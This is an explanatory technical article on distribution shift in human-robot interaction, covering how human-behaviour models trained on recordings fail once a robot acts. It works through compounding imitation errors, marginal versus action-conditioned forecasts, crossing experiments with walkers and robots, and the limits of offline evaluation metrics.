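# Distribution shift between recorded and live human behaviour in human-robot interaction

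## How does recorded human behaviour differ from behaviour beside a robot?

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work on the same task in the same space. The robot needs to forecast what the person will do next, and engineers usually build that forecast from recordings of people. For example, a person and a robot arm might reach at the same moment for two objects on a shelf, a can and a pepper. If the arm moves towards the can, the person will probably take the pepper, and vice versa. A forecast that leaves out the robot's plan gives both objects the same odds, and a cautious robot may then reach for neither. *INTERACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents a forecasting model for this kind of task, trained first on recordings of two people working together.

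Another problem is that both arms in the recordings were human. Kedia and colleagues hypothesize that people react to a moving robot arm much as they react to a human one, and they add a smaller set of recordings with a real robot arm to adjust the model. If people hesitate or back away from the robot instead, the model has learned the wrong reactions. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift, meaning that the probabilities in the training data differ from those in use. In human-robot interaction, the robot's own actions cause part of the shift.

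### Human models and their uses

A human model is any learned or hand-built rule that predicts what a person will do and that a robot uses to plan or train. Most models in this field take one of three forms.

A motion forecaster predicts future body positions from recent ones. The model for the shelf task takes about a second of movement and outputs a sequence of upper-body poses. It is trained to assign the highest possible probability to the movements people actually made. Many such forecasters developed from work on human crowds. *AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting human motion over long interactions, describes the common shortcut of treating the robot as another human neighbour.

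A behaviour-cloned partner follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained by supervised learning to copy recorded human actions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, cloned players of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. They recorded pairs of people playing over the web, kept roughly 16 games for each kitchen layout, and trained a small network to give a probability to each of the six possible actions in a given state. The cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the team added a rule that made a stuck cook take a random action.

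A goal-and-reward model starts from a theory of why people act. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, suppose that a person heads for some goal $g$ and mostly takes sensible steps towards it. If the person stands at $h_k$, the probability that they move next to $h_{k+1}$ is

$$P(h_{k+1} \mid g, h_k) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_g(h_{k+1})\big)$$

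where $V_g$ is the value of a position to someone who wants $g$, and rises as the goal gets nearer. The number $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks good steps. At $\beta = 0$ every step is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best one. Bayes' rule then works backwards from steps to goals, so that each step towards the can raises the probability that the person wants the can. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, use a richer version for simulated driving. They describe the person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as making progress and keeping clear of the other car, and estimate the weights from recorded choices.

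Robots use these models to plan during a task and to train in simulation. During a task, Liu and colleagues' robot infers the person's next goal while the person is still moving, recomputes who should do what, and changes its actions to match. A wrong guess does some harm, but the robot can correct it as the person keeps moving. Simulation is useful because reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error, needs far more interaction than real people can safely or cheaply supply, so engineers have the robot practise with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues trained agents this way beside their cloned cooks. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, did the same for object handovers, with models built from recordings of 13 pairs of people passing things to each other. Errors are probably harder to undo in training, since a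 policy can come to depend on them before the robot works with a real person. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a cloned model's errors.

### Recordings, live behaviour and the loop between them

Offline data are recordings of human behaviour made before the robot's current policy went into use. They may show people alone, with each other, or beside an older version of the same robot. Online behaviour is what people do while the deployed robot acts beside them.

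Recorded and live behaviour also lead to different ways of testing. In open-loop evaluation, researchers score a model or a robot against a fixed recording that the robot cannot alter. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that this assumes that the robot keeps meeting the same distribution of situations as in training and that the person's goals stay the same. Suppose a household robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter, while in the recording the user carries the bowl to the dining table. Researchers score the robot's action as right or wrong, and the recording continues as though the robot had never moved the bowl. In closed-loop evaluation, a real or simulated person responds to the robot. That person finds the bowl on the counter and might put it back, carry it to the table later, or make the cereal there.

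A forecast of human movement can be marginal, meaning it does not depend on what the robot will do, or action-conditioned, meaning it assumes one particular robot action. Kedia and colleagues write the marginal form as $P(z_H \mid \phi)$ and the action-conditioned form as $P(z_H \mid \phi, a_R)$, where $z_H$ is the person's future movement, $\phi$ is the recent history of the scene and $a_R$ is the place the robot plans to reach.

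The two distinctions are easy to confuse. The cloned cook receives its partner's current position from the game state, so it can react to where the partner has gone and take part in a closed-loop test. Its prediction is still marginal, because it receives no information about where the partner intends to go next. Some human models cannot react even to where the partner has gone. Jiang and colleagues call a human model "open-loop" if it generates the person's actions independently of the robot's, so their term describes how the model works rather than how it is scored.

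### Which probabilities change

One moment of interaction has three ingredients: the situation $s$, the robot's action $a_R$ and the person's action $a_H$. The probability of finding all three together splits into three factors,

$$p(s, a_R, a_H) = d(s)\;\pi(a_R \mid s)\;h(a_H \mid s, a_R)$$

where $d$ gives how often each situation comes up, $\pi$ is the robot's policy, and $h$ is the human response. The split is only the chain rule of probability, so it holds whatever people are like. A recording has its own version of each factor. In a recording of two people, the second person's habits stand where $\pi$ will later stand.

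In covariate shift, $d$ changes and $h$ stays the same. For example, the robot arm might stall halfway along the shelf, where no recorded partner ever stopped, while the person does exactly what they would have done if a human colleague had stalled there. In response shift, $h$ changes. For example, the robot arm makes the same movement as the recorded partner, but the person, who took the pepper last time, steps back and waits.

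A new robot policy disturbs more than its own factor. The next situation grows out of the present one and out of what both parties just did, so a change in $\pi$ soon changes $d$ as well. It also spoils marginal predictions. The correct marginal forecast is an average of the human response over the robot's possible actions,

$$m(a_H \mid s) = \sum_{a_R} \pi(a_R \mid s)\,h(a_H \mid s, a_R)$$

and the weights in that average are the policy. If the robot starts to favour the can, the right value of $m$ changes even though no person has changed in any way. To someone who watches only the marginal forecast this looks just like response shift. So the border between the two kinds of shift depends on what the model counts as part of the situation. The same goes for experience: a person who has watched the robot drop a cup may treat it differently afterwards, and whether that counts as a new situation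 or a new response depends on whether the model keeps a record of the dropped cup.

*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) separates response shift from covariate shift most clearly. The study simulates pedestrian crowds in which some people make way for the robot and others ignore it. These responses differ between individuals and places and can change over time, which is response shift, so the robot has to estimate who is reacting to it. The estimator also faces covariate shift, because a robot that acts on the estimates ends up in situations that were missing from the training data. Santjoko and colleagues addressed this separately by letting the robot run, labelling the situations it reached and retraining the estimator on them, which raised its average accuracy from 77.27% to 84.78%. This relied on true labels from the simulator, which nobody has for real pedestrians.

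Terminology for these shifts varies. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) factorise a single step of interaction in a similar way, though for any learning agent, and ask which component changed. A person beside the robot would presumably fall under their "transition dynamics", the rule by which the world moves from one state to the next. When a robot meets new situations only because learning has updated its policy, they class this as an effect rather than a source of shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the change in other agents' behaviour that follows a change in the robot's controller "endogenous distribution shift". A plainer term is policy-induced shift, meaning any shift that the robot's own actions cause. The classification matters little for the human model, because its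 data are out of date either way.

### Where the shift comes from

**Recordings without a robot.** Swamy and colleagues first trained their driving models on data in which the person drives alone. Such data teach a model to stay on the road and in its lane, but not how a driver makes room for another car. In a handover experiment by Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), reported in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, a gripper released an object when the person pulled with a force of 3 newtons, or after ten seconds if they did not. Some people pulled straight away, while others held the object without pulling hard enough to open the gripper, and some of these told the robot to release it. Recordings of two people passing objects seem unlikely to contain much of this behaviour.

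Differences in people or settings between recordings and live use sometimes have only mild effects. *HABIT* (2026), which presents a dataset for training robot arms to work around people, reports only modest losses in performance when the people in the scene had different clothing or body outlines, and suggests that the variety of operators and clothes in the training data helped. With two people present instead of one, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once. One would expect failures there, because the recordings showed only one person and one robot, but two collisions are weak evidence.

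A change of setting can also make the robot's job easier. In *COOPERA* (2025), a study of long-term household assistance, some people recorded their routines hour by hour from 9 am to 9 pm, while others worked with the robot in a short live session. The robot did as well with the live participants, and in some cases better. After talking to them, the researchers concluded that the live participants had followed their usual weekly routine from memory, which is more regular than a real day. The live session may well be a less faithful sample of life at home than the recordings.

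Patel and Chernova argue that when a household robot puts an object where the user would not have put it, the home drifts away from the states in the recordings and the robot errs more often from then on. Similarly, a robot that plans with a slightly wrong model of a person steers towards situations that the model covers badly, and the errors can grow as the task goes on.

People change what they do in response to the robot, as the user who makes cereal at the counter does. Successful help also changes behaviour. Patel and Chernova note that a user freed from one chore will turn to another, which in the recordings comes later in the day or not at all. People also learn the robot's habits. Carroll and colleagues saw players work out the fixed route by which some agents carried soup to the counter, and keep out of the way. The cloned cooks could not do this, because a cloned policy does not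 change after training. The user making cereal in a new place may only be responding to a new situation in the same way as before, whereas players who learn the route change how they respond.

People's behaviour beside a robot can change over weeks. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who used a guide robot in a museum over three weeks. At first the participants tried out its functions. Later they used them with a purpose, and increasingly let the robot ask bystanders to move when the place was noisy or crowded, while they spoke for themselves in quieter spots. Six people are too few to show how common this is. People may also respond less readily to a robot over time. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot urged people to get up from their chairs, and fewer stood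 up immediately in the second session than in the first, possibly because the novelty had worn off.

People's behaviour around a robot does not always take weeks to change. Khanna and colleagues found that 48 of 68 people changed how they took objects from a robot within one session. Of those, 27 changed substantially, for example from pulling promptly to not pulling at all. Familiarity may not be the only cause, because the robot also failed on purpose and explained its failures differently from round to round.

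The first two of these sources arise from the choice of which people to record and where, not from the robot. The robot does cause the states that follow from its errors and people's responses to its actions. Changes over weeks have both kinds of cause, since people get used to the robot but also fall ill, move house and take up new habits. Researchers cannot separate these effects in a study where everyone uses the robot.

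Recording more kinds of people in more kinds of rooms should reduce the shift that the robot does not cause. It does much less to reduce policy-induced shift, because any fix to the robot changes its policy again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* describes this circular problem for a robot moving among agents that react to it. Engineers run the robot without a safety margin, measure its forecast errors, and set a margin large enough to cover them. The robot then moves differently and the other agents react to the new movement, so the margin is based on errors measured under a policy that is no longer in use.

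## Why does a model that fits the recordings fail once the robot acts?

Engineers usually test a model of human behaviour on recordings they held back from training. This measures how often the model errs in the situations the recorded people reached with the partners they had. A deployed robot changes both the situations and the partner, so a low error rate on the held-back recordings is a much weaker guarantee than it looks.

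### Small errors compound

The oldest explanation comes from imitation learning, the study of policies that copy an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a behaviour-cloned policy can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a clone picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that no step can cost more than 1. Until its first mistake, the clone stays in situations that the expert could have reached, so the chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is on average no more than $\epsilon$. After the mistake, the clone may be somewhere the recordings never covered. Nobody knows how accurate it is there, so the proof has to allow for the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. That makes $T$ chances of a first mistake,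 each with probability $\epsilon$ and each costing up to $T$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\hat\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the clone and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) expresses the expected loss as a sum for the bad case, in which the first mistake spoils its own step and every later one. The first mistake comes at step one with probability $\epsilon$ and spoils all $T$ steps, or at step two with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and spoils $T-1$ steps, and so on. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the expected number of spoiled steps is 4.9 in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the length of the task therefore almost quadruples the loss when a mistake spoils all later steps, instead of just doubling it.

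Forecasters that build a long forecast by feeding each output back in as the next input have the same weakness. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula for an example due to Kääriäinen, in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input but later has to use its own. If it errs 1% of the time in training, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with the one that the training error would suggest.

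The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. At the shelf, an arm that reaches for the wrong object can withdraw and lose a second or two, but knocking the can to the floor may end the task. The condition on $\epsilon$ is also hard to meet, because it requires the expert's advice in situations the expert would not have got into. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects this advice.

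Later theory disagrees about how much of the growth is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm escapes the quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reaches a kinder result for clones trained with log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the recorded action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

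$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, here taken over whole runs of the task. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The task length $T$ does not appear explicitly, but $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ if a policy may follow a different rule at every step. The total loss can also be larger on a longer task, because a run that goes wrong can waste more steps.

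This may not help much with models of people. The right side shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate, so the inequality can hold only if the expert's true policy is among the candidates. A small network like the cloned cooks in Overcooked probably cannot represent any player's true policy, and those cooks were fitted to only 16 games per kitchen. People also vary what they do in the same situation, a case that *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* treats separately.

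All of these bounds also assume, more basically, that the clone and the expert act in the same world. Collaboration violates this assumption because a cloned cook who practises with a robot has a new partner. From the first step, before the clone has made any mistake, the robot may stand where no recorded partner stood, and then $\epsilon$ no longer describes the clone's accuracy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a theoretical paper on continuous control, notes that a good fit to expert data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories.

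Patel and Chernova carry the compounding argument over to a household robot. In their Theorem 1, the robot starts with a probability $\varepsilon_0$ of making a mistake at each step, where a mistake is an action that moves the home away from the intended state. Every mistake adds a fixed amount $k$ to this probability until it reaches 1, after which the robot errs at every step. Getting there takes

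$$S = \frac{1-\varepsilon_0}{k}$$

mistakes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it has happened by step

$$t = \left(\frac{\sqrt{L/2}+\sqrt{L/2+4\varepsilon_0 S}}{2\varepsilon_0}\right)^2, \qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

If the initial error is 0.05, each mistake adds 0.05 to it, and the failure probability $\delta$ is 0.05, then $S = 0.95/0.05 = 19$ mistakes suffice, $L$ is about 3, and the bound gives about 1,243 steps.

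This upper limit is very loose because the proof uses the robot's initial error rate throughout, leaving out the rise that the theorem is about. At a constant 5%, the robot would make about 62 mistakes in 1,243 steps. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent chance events is likely to fall below its average, allows for a shortfall of 43, which leaves the required 19. If the error rate rises as the model assumes, the first mistake takes 20 steps on average, the second another 10, and the nineteenth only about one more. The average total is 71 steps, and the robot collapses within 116 steps with 95% probability, which is less than a tenth of the 1,243 steps in the theorem's guarantee.

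However, the model also assumes that the robot never recovers. Its error rate only rises, because nobody carries the misplaced bowl back to the table and the robot never returns to a familiar state. Suppose instead that at every step someone corrects each outstanding mistake with probability 0.25, and that each correction removes the 0.05 that the mistake added to the error rate. New mistakes and corrections then balance when an average of 0.25 mistakes are outstanding, and the error rate settles near 6%. If the probability of correction is 0.05 or less, mistakes still accumulate.

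Whether the robot's performance collapses depends on how fast people repair its mistakes compared with how fast those mistakes cause new ones. Theorem 1 assumes that people never repair mistakes, which seems too pessimistic for an occupied home, since even the simulated users in Patel and Chernova's experiment sometimes put objects back. Repairing mistakes takes effort from the user, though, so a robot with a stable error rate may still be more trouble than it is worth.

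### A marginal model absorbs the recorded partner's habits

A forecast can also fail when the robot has made no mistake at all. At the shelf, suppose that people follow a simple pattern. If their partner reaches for the left object, they take the right one with probability 0.9, and if their partner reaches for the right object, they take it too with probability 0.1. The recorded partner, who was human, reached left 80% of the time. The correct marginal forecast that the person takes the right object is then

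$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Now a robot takes the partner's place and reaches left only 20% of the time, perhaps because of where its base stands. The correct forecast becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The person's response probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, are the same in both lines. A model that learned from the recordings to always predict the right-hand object would be correct 74% of the time in the recordings but only 26% of the time beside the robot, which is worse than chance. A model that predicts whichever object the partner leaves would be correct 90% of the time in both cases.

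The marginal forecast is a poor basis for planning even if the robot copies the recorded partner's habits exactly. In the example, the two partners reach for the same object 10% of the time, whichever way the first one reaches. A planner that has only the marginal forecast must treat the person's choice as independent of its own, so it estimates the risk of a clash as 26% if it reaches left and 74% if it reaches right. More recordings would not help, because 74% is the correct marginal probability that the person reaches right.

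Acting on the forecast can make it less accurate. A robot programmed to avoid clashes will always reach left, where the predicted risk is lower, at 26%. People then take the right-hand object 90% of the time, and if engineers retrain the marginal model on this new behaviour, it will forecast 90%. The model now predicts a clash in nine out of ten reaches to the right, but the true figure is still one in ten. Because the robot never reaches right, it never collects the evidence that would correct the forecast. The model still scores better than before on every open-loop test, because it now predicts people's choices correctly 90% of the time.

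Kedia and colleagues recorded 135 episodes in which a robot arm reached for one of two objects in a cabinet. They report that people waited if the arm went for the object near them, and reached at the same time if it went for the other one. A marginal forecast, which does not depend on the arm's choice, would blend waiting and reaching in proportion to how often the arm had gone for each object. These patterns come from the task description rather than measured frequencies, so they show how people's responses depend on the arm's choice but not how strongly.

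An action-conditioned forecast avoids the averaging, but it still depends on who the recorded partner was. In 100 recordings of the example, the partner reached right only 20 times. The robot reaches right 80% of the time, so most of its forecasts rely on those 20 recordings.

The recorded partner may also have been following the person, reaching left because the person was already leaning to the right. The figure of 0.9 would then partly reflect the partner adapting to the person, and people would make way less often for a robot that reaches left without looking. Influence also runs both ways in another of Kedia and colleagues' tasks, where whoever moves first makes the other wait. In all of their robot recordings, a person steered the arm remotely with their own hand movements. The robot's choices were therefore a human operator's, and a robot that plans for itself may choose differently.

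### People treat robots and human partners differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the person's way of responding stays fixed, and much work on distribution shift makes the same assumption. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) deal only with covariate shift, on the grounds that the robot running the policy is usually fixed, and they test their method on simulated robots with noise added to the environment. Considering only covariate shift is reasonable for a robot that works alone, but a person beside the robot can start to respond differently to the same robot behaviour.

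The best data come from a study of walking, *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), in which seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium and through a gate between high walls. Beyond the gate, a wheeled robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second, never reacting to them. The researchers measured each walker's speed before the gate and timed the robot to reach the crossing point up to 0.6 seconds before or after the walker. They used the speed and direction of both at the start of the encounter to predict which would pass first, and compared this with which did.

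Vassallo and colleagues analysed 243 crossings between a walker and a robot. The walker was due to pass first in 174 of them but gave way in 70 of those (40%), while no walker who was due to pass second went first. By contrast, in the earlier experiments with two people that their set-up imitated, the crossing order could be predicted with 95% confidence when the walkers were still 2.5 metres from the crossing point, before either had adjusted course.

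In other respects people treated the robot much like a pedestrian. They hardly adjusted their path if the predicted gap was more than a metre, and they finished avoiding the robot well before the closest approach. The smallest distance between walker and robot averaged 0.83 metres, compared with 0.81 metres between two pedestrians in similar conditions. A forecaster trained on pedestrians might therefore have predicted the gap quite well. But if it never predicted a change in the crossing order, it would have been wrong about who went first in 29% of all trials.

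This robot differed from a pedestrian because it was a machine and because it never gave way. To find out which difference mattered, the team programmed the same type of robot to follow the avoidance rules of human walkers. It steered behind a walker who was due to pass first and otherwise passed ahead. *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for ten volunteers.

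| | Robot that holds its course (2016) | Robot that follows human avoidance rules (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 7 | 10 |
| Crossings analysed | 243 | 279 |
| Walker due to pass first | 174 | 166 |
| Walker gave way despite being due first | 70 (40%) | 22 (13%) |
| Walker went first despite being due second | 0 | 3 |

Vassallo and colleagues conclude that people behave with such a robot much as they do with another walker. But the drop from 40% to 13% probably overstates the change in people, because a robot that steers behind the walker helps to preserve the order of crossing whatever the walker does. The later participants also heard in their instructions that the robot might adapt to them, whereas the earlier ones heard only that a moving obstacle could get in their way. Both groups were small, and the figures for pairs of pedestrians come from other experiments with other people.

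Calling this response shift is also difficult because the term covers only changed responses to the same action. A robot that holds its course acts differently from a pedestrian who shares the work of avoidance, and people might well give way just as often to a pedestrian who did the same as the robot. If so, the walkers' response never changed, and the older recordings simply contained no partner who refused to yield. The two studies are good evidence that predictions based on pedestrian data are wrong about who gives way to a robot of this kind, but weaker evidence that people react differently to a machine as such.

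To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the partner while keeping its movement the same. Keenan and Dessing (2025) did this in virtual reality in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*. Participants took a small peg from either a human avatar or a robot arm, and the peg followed identical paths in both cases, copied from an actor's recorded movements. The final sample was 19 people, with 288 handovers from each partner. Because the movement was matched, a consistent difference in how people took the peg would have to come from the partner's appearance.

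Keenan and Dessing's main experiments varied the movement of the robot arm instead. In one, 24 people took the peg from an arm that moved smoothly, at constant speed, with constant acceleration or in two phases. People performed better with smooth movement. Keenan and Dessing attribute the benefit mainly to the arm's final slowdown before the pickup, not to a general resemblance to human motion. People also did better when the arm showed early which way round they would have to take the peg.

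Such details matter for action-conditioned forecasts because the modeller has to choose how to describe the robot's action. Kedia and colleagues' model gives the same forecast for two arms that have moved alike so far and are heading for the same spot, even if one will brake gently and the other will arrive at full speed. If people respond to the braking and the model leaves it out, a change in how the arm brakes will look like a change in how people behave.

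People's behaviour also depends on the type of robot. *From HRI to CRI*, a study of 28 people who passed through a gate alongside a robot, found that they were more cautious and more inclined to follow social rules around a smart wheelchair than around a humanoid. The result is qualitative and the two robots differ in many ways, but it suggests that recordings of people around one robot may not show how they would behave around another.

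Vassallo and colleagues offer several reasons why people gave way to the robot that held its course. The walkers did not know how it was controlled or where it was going, they had little experience with such machines, and it looked heavy enough to hurt their legs. Practice would presumably make the first two reasons matter less, but would have less effect on the third, because people would still have good reason to be careful around 25 kilograms of metal.

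### Help frees people for new goals

People also change their goals. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy user who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the user may find time to make a vegetable omelette. The recordings contain no omelettes, so a robot trained on them has not learned to help make one.

Theorem 2 in their paper deals with this case. Let $V(\pi, g)$ be the joint value when the robot follows policy $\pi$ and the person pursues goals $g$, that is, the worth of the goals achieved minus the person's effort. The recorded goals are $g_0$, and $H(\pi)$ stands for the goals the person adopts in response to $\pi$. Engineers who work from recordings choose the policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ that maximises $V(\pi, g_0)$. Patel and Chernova prove that

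$$\max_{\pi} V\big(\pi, H(\pi)\big) \;\ge\; V\big(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}})\big)$$

The inequality holds almost automatically, because $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the candidates on the left. It matters only if it is strict, because another robot could then deliver value that the one built from recordings misses. Patel and Chernova claim a strict gain whenever the person adopts goals that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does not serve optimally. In a corollary, they make the stronger claim that a gap exists if and only if the person's goals change.

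The corollary is too strong, as some invented values for the breakfast example show.

| Joint value | User makes scrambled eggs | User makes an omelette |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makes toast and hash browns | 6 | 8 |
| Robot chops vegetables | 3 | 7 |

The recordings show only scrambled eggs, so the engineers pick toast and hash browns for the robot, with a value of 6 against 3 for the next best option. The user then switches to omelettes, and the value of toast and hash browns rises to 8. They are still the robot's best contribution, since the next best option has a value of 7, so no value is lost even though the user's goals have changed.

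If chopping vegetables for an omelette is now worth 9 instead of 7, toast and hash browns are no longer optimal for the new goal, so the theorem's condition holds. The proof's conclusion of a strict gain rests on some other policy doing better under the new goals. But those goals are held fixed while the policy changes, and the better policy would itself change them. With the robot busy chopping, the user has to make the toast again, may feel rushed, and may fall back on scrambled eggs. If that happens, the value of chopping drops to 3, and the engineers' original choice, at 8, was the best.

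An assumption that Patel and Chernova make elsewhere in the argument repairs this step. They suppose that the person chooses goals so as to maximise the same joint value as the robot. Such a person would not settle for 3 when 9 was on offer. If $\pi'$ is a policy that serves the new goals better than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does, then

$$V\big(\pi', H(\pi')\big) \;\ge\; V\big(\pi', H(\pi_{\text{off}})\big) \;>\; V\big(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}})\big)$$

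The first step holds because the person picks the best goals available given $\pi'$, and the second because $\pi'$ is better for the omelette. A strict gain therefore requires that the goals change, that the old policy is no longer the best one for the new goals, and that the person's next change of goals does not cancel the improvement. The last condition is guaranteed if the person maximises exactly, but people may not. For example, the walkers who let the robot go first even though they were ahead of it chose what Vassallo and colleagues consider an inefficient way to avoid a collision.

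Under the same assumption, that people change their goals only when this raises the joint value, the change cannot make the robot less useful than it was for the recorded goals. In the table, toast and hash browns have a value of 6 in the recordings and 8 in use. An evaluation on recordings would underrate the robot, though it may still be less useful than a better robot could be. Compounding errors would make such an evaluation overrate the robot, because the recordings leave out the damage those errors cause.

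Patel and Chernova acknowledge that long studies in real homes are needed to learn how often people take up new goals when a robot helps them, and how much worse the robot performs if it doesn't expect this. Their simulation cannot measure either, because its users can pursue a recorded goal earlier but never form a new one.

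## How can the shift be measured?

The easiest way to test a human model is to compare it with held-back recordings, which requires no robot. More informative tests require a simulator, a log of the robot's choices, or new sessions with people. Much of the evidence on how these tests compare comes from driving, where researchers have simulators and large sets of recordings.

### Displacement error on a recording

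Researchers usually score motion forecasters by distance. If the person was at position $p_t$ at step $t$ and the forecaster expected $\hat p_t$, then over $T$ steps the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

A forecast of a hand's position that is off by 2, 5 and 11 centimetres at three successive steps has an average displacement error (ADE) of 6 centimetres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 11 centimetres.

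Many forecasters output several possible futures, and researchers often score only the closest one. At the shelf, a forecaster that always predicts both objects would have a minimum FDE near zero. It would keep that score beside the robot, even though the share of people who take the right-hand object falls from 74% to 26%. The robot still could not use those forecasts to decide which object to leave for the person.

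A recording also cannot show how acting on a forecast would have changed the scene. Suppose the forecast is that the person will take the can. A robot using this forecast leaves the can alone, and the person takes it because it is free. In the recording, a human partner took the can and the person took the pepper, so the forecast counts as an error. It is more dangerous when a forecast matches the recording but fails with a live robot. A forecast that the person will take the pepper counts as correct, but the robot then lunges for the can and the person steps back from the shelf.

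An action-conditioned forecaster solves only part of this problem. Researchers can check its forecast for the action that the recorded partner took, but a robot plans by comparing forecasts for several actions. At the shelf, the recorded partner always reached for one object or the other, so researchers cannot check the forecast of what the person would do if the robot waited.

Scores from recordings can also mislead engineers who train the robot's own behaviour. In *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tiezzi, Apicella and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to answer waves and handshakes and to accept objects. The error on held-back recordings did not identify the policy that succeeded most often with real people. They then trained a classifier to recognise each behaviour from the robot's joint movements, and scored each policy by how often the classifier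 recognised the intended behaviour. These scores agreed better with success rates on the robot. But the policy still receives camera images from the recording, so if it offers the wrong hand, the person in the images carries on as before. Tiezzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the policy behaves much as the robot did in the recordings.

### Error measured while the robot acts

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the shift matters for driving. They use the term "dynamics gap" for the difference between a recorded car, which ignores the forecasts, and a car that acts on them. To isolate this gap, they recorded 59,944 scenarios in a traffic simulator and trained all their forecasters on part of them. The static error is a forecaster's average displacement error (ADE) on the recordings.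 To measure the dynamic error, they fed each forecaster's predictions to a planner that controlled a car's speed in the same simulator, and compared those predictions with what the other road users then did.

The team used two planners. RVO picks a speed that avoids collisions with a single forecast path for each road user. DESPOT considers many possible futures and accounts for how its own actions affect others. The team tested eight forecasters, from a constant-velocity rule to neural networks, in 50 scenarios with each planner. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

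A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with the driving score, since larger errors should mean worse driving. Tran and colleagues report how far the static error's correlation was from −1 and how much of that gap the dynamic error removed. These figures imply the following correlations.

| | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static error and driving score | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Dynamic error and driving score | −0.77 | −0.51 |

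With RVO, the static error did not predict driving performance. With DESPOT, driving tended to be better when the forecasters were less accurate, but Tran and colleagues discount this pattern because it was not statistically significant. They calculate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the shortfall with RVO and 70% with DESPOT.

These percentages cannot be added together. With RVO, allowing for several guesses per forecast removed 0.70 of the shortfall of 1.00, and using the dynamic error removed 0.77, so the two improvements must overlap. There are also only eight forecasters. If each contributes one point, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the −0.51 for DESPOT is not significant. The dynamic error and the driving score come from the same runs, so a forecaster that happened to get difficult traffic would do badly on both.

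A forecast can also come too late to be useful, and displacement error on a recording does not measure this. When the DESPOT planner had to run in real time, the constant-velocity rule, which takes a millisecond, gave a driving score of 0.753, while a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds gave 0.637. With thirty times as long to plan, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742.

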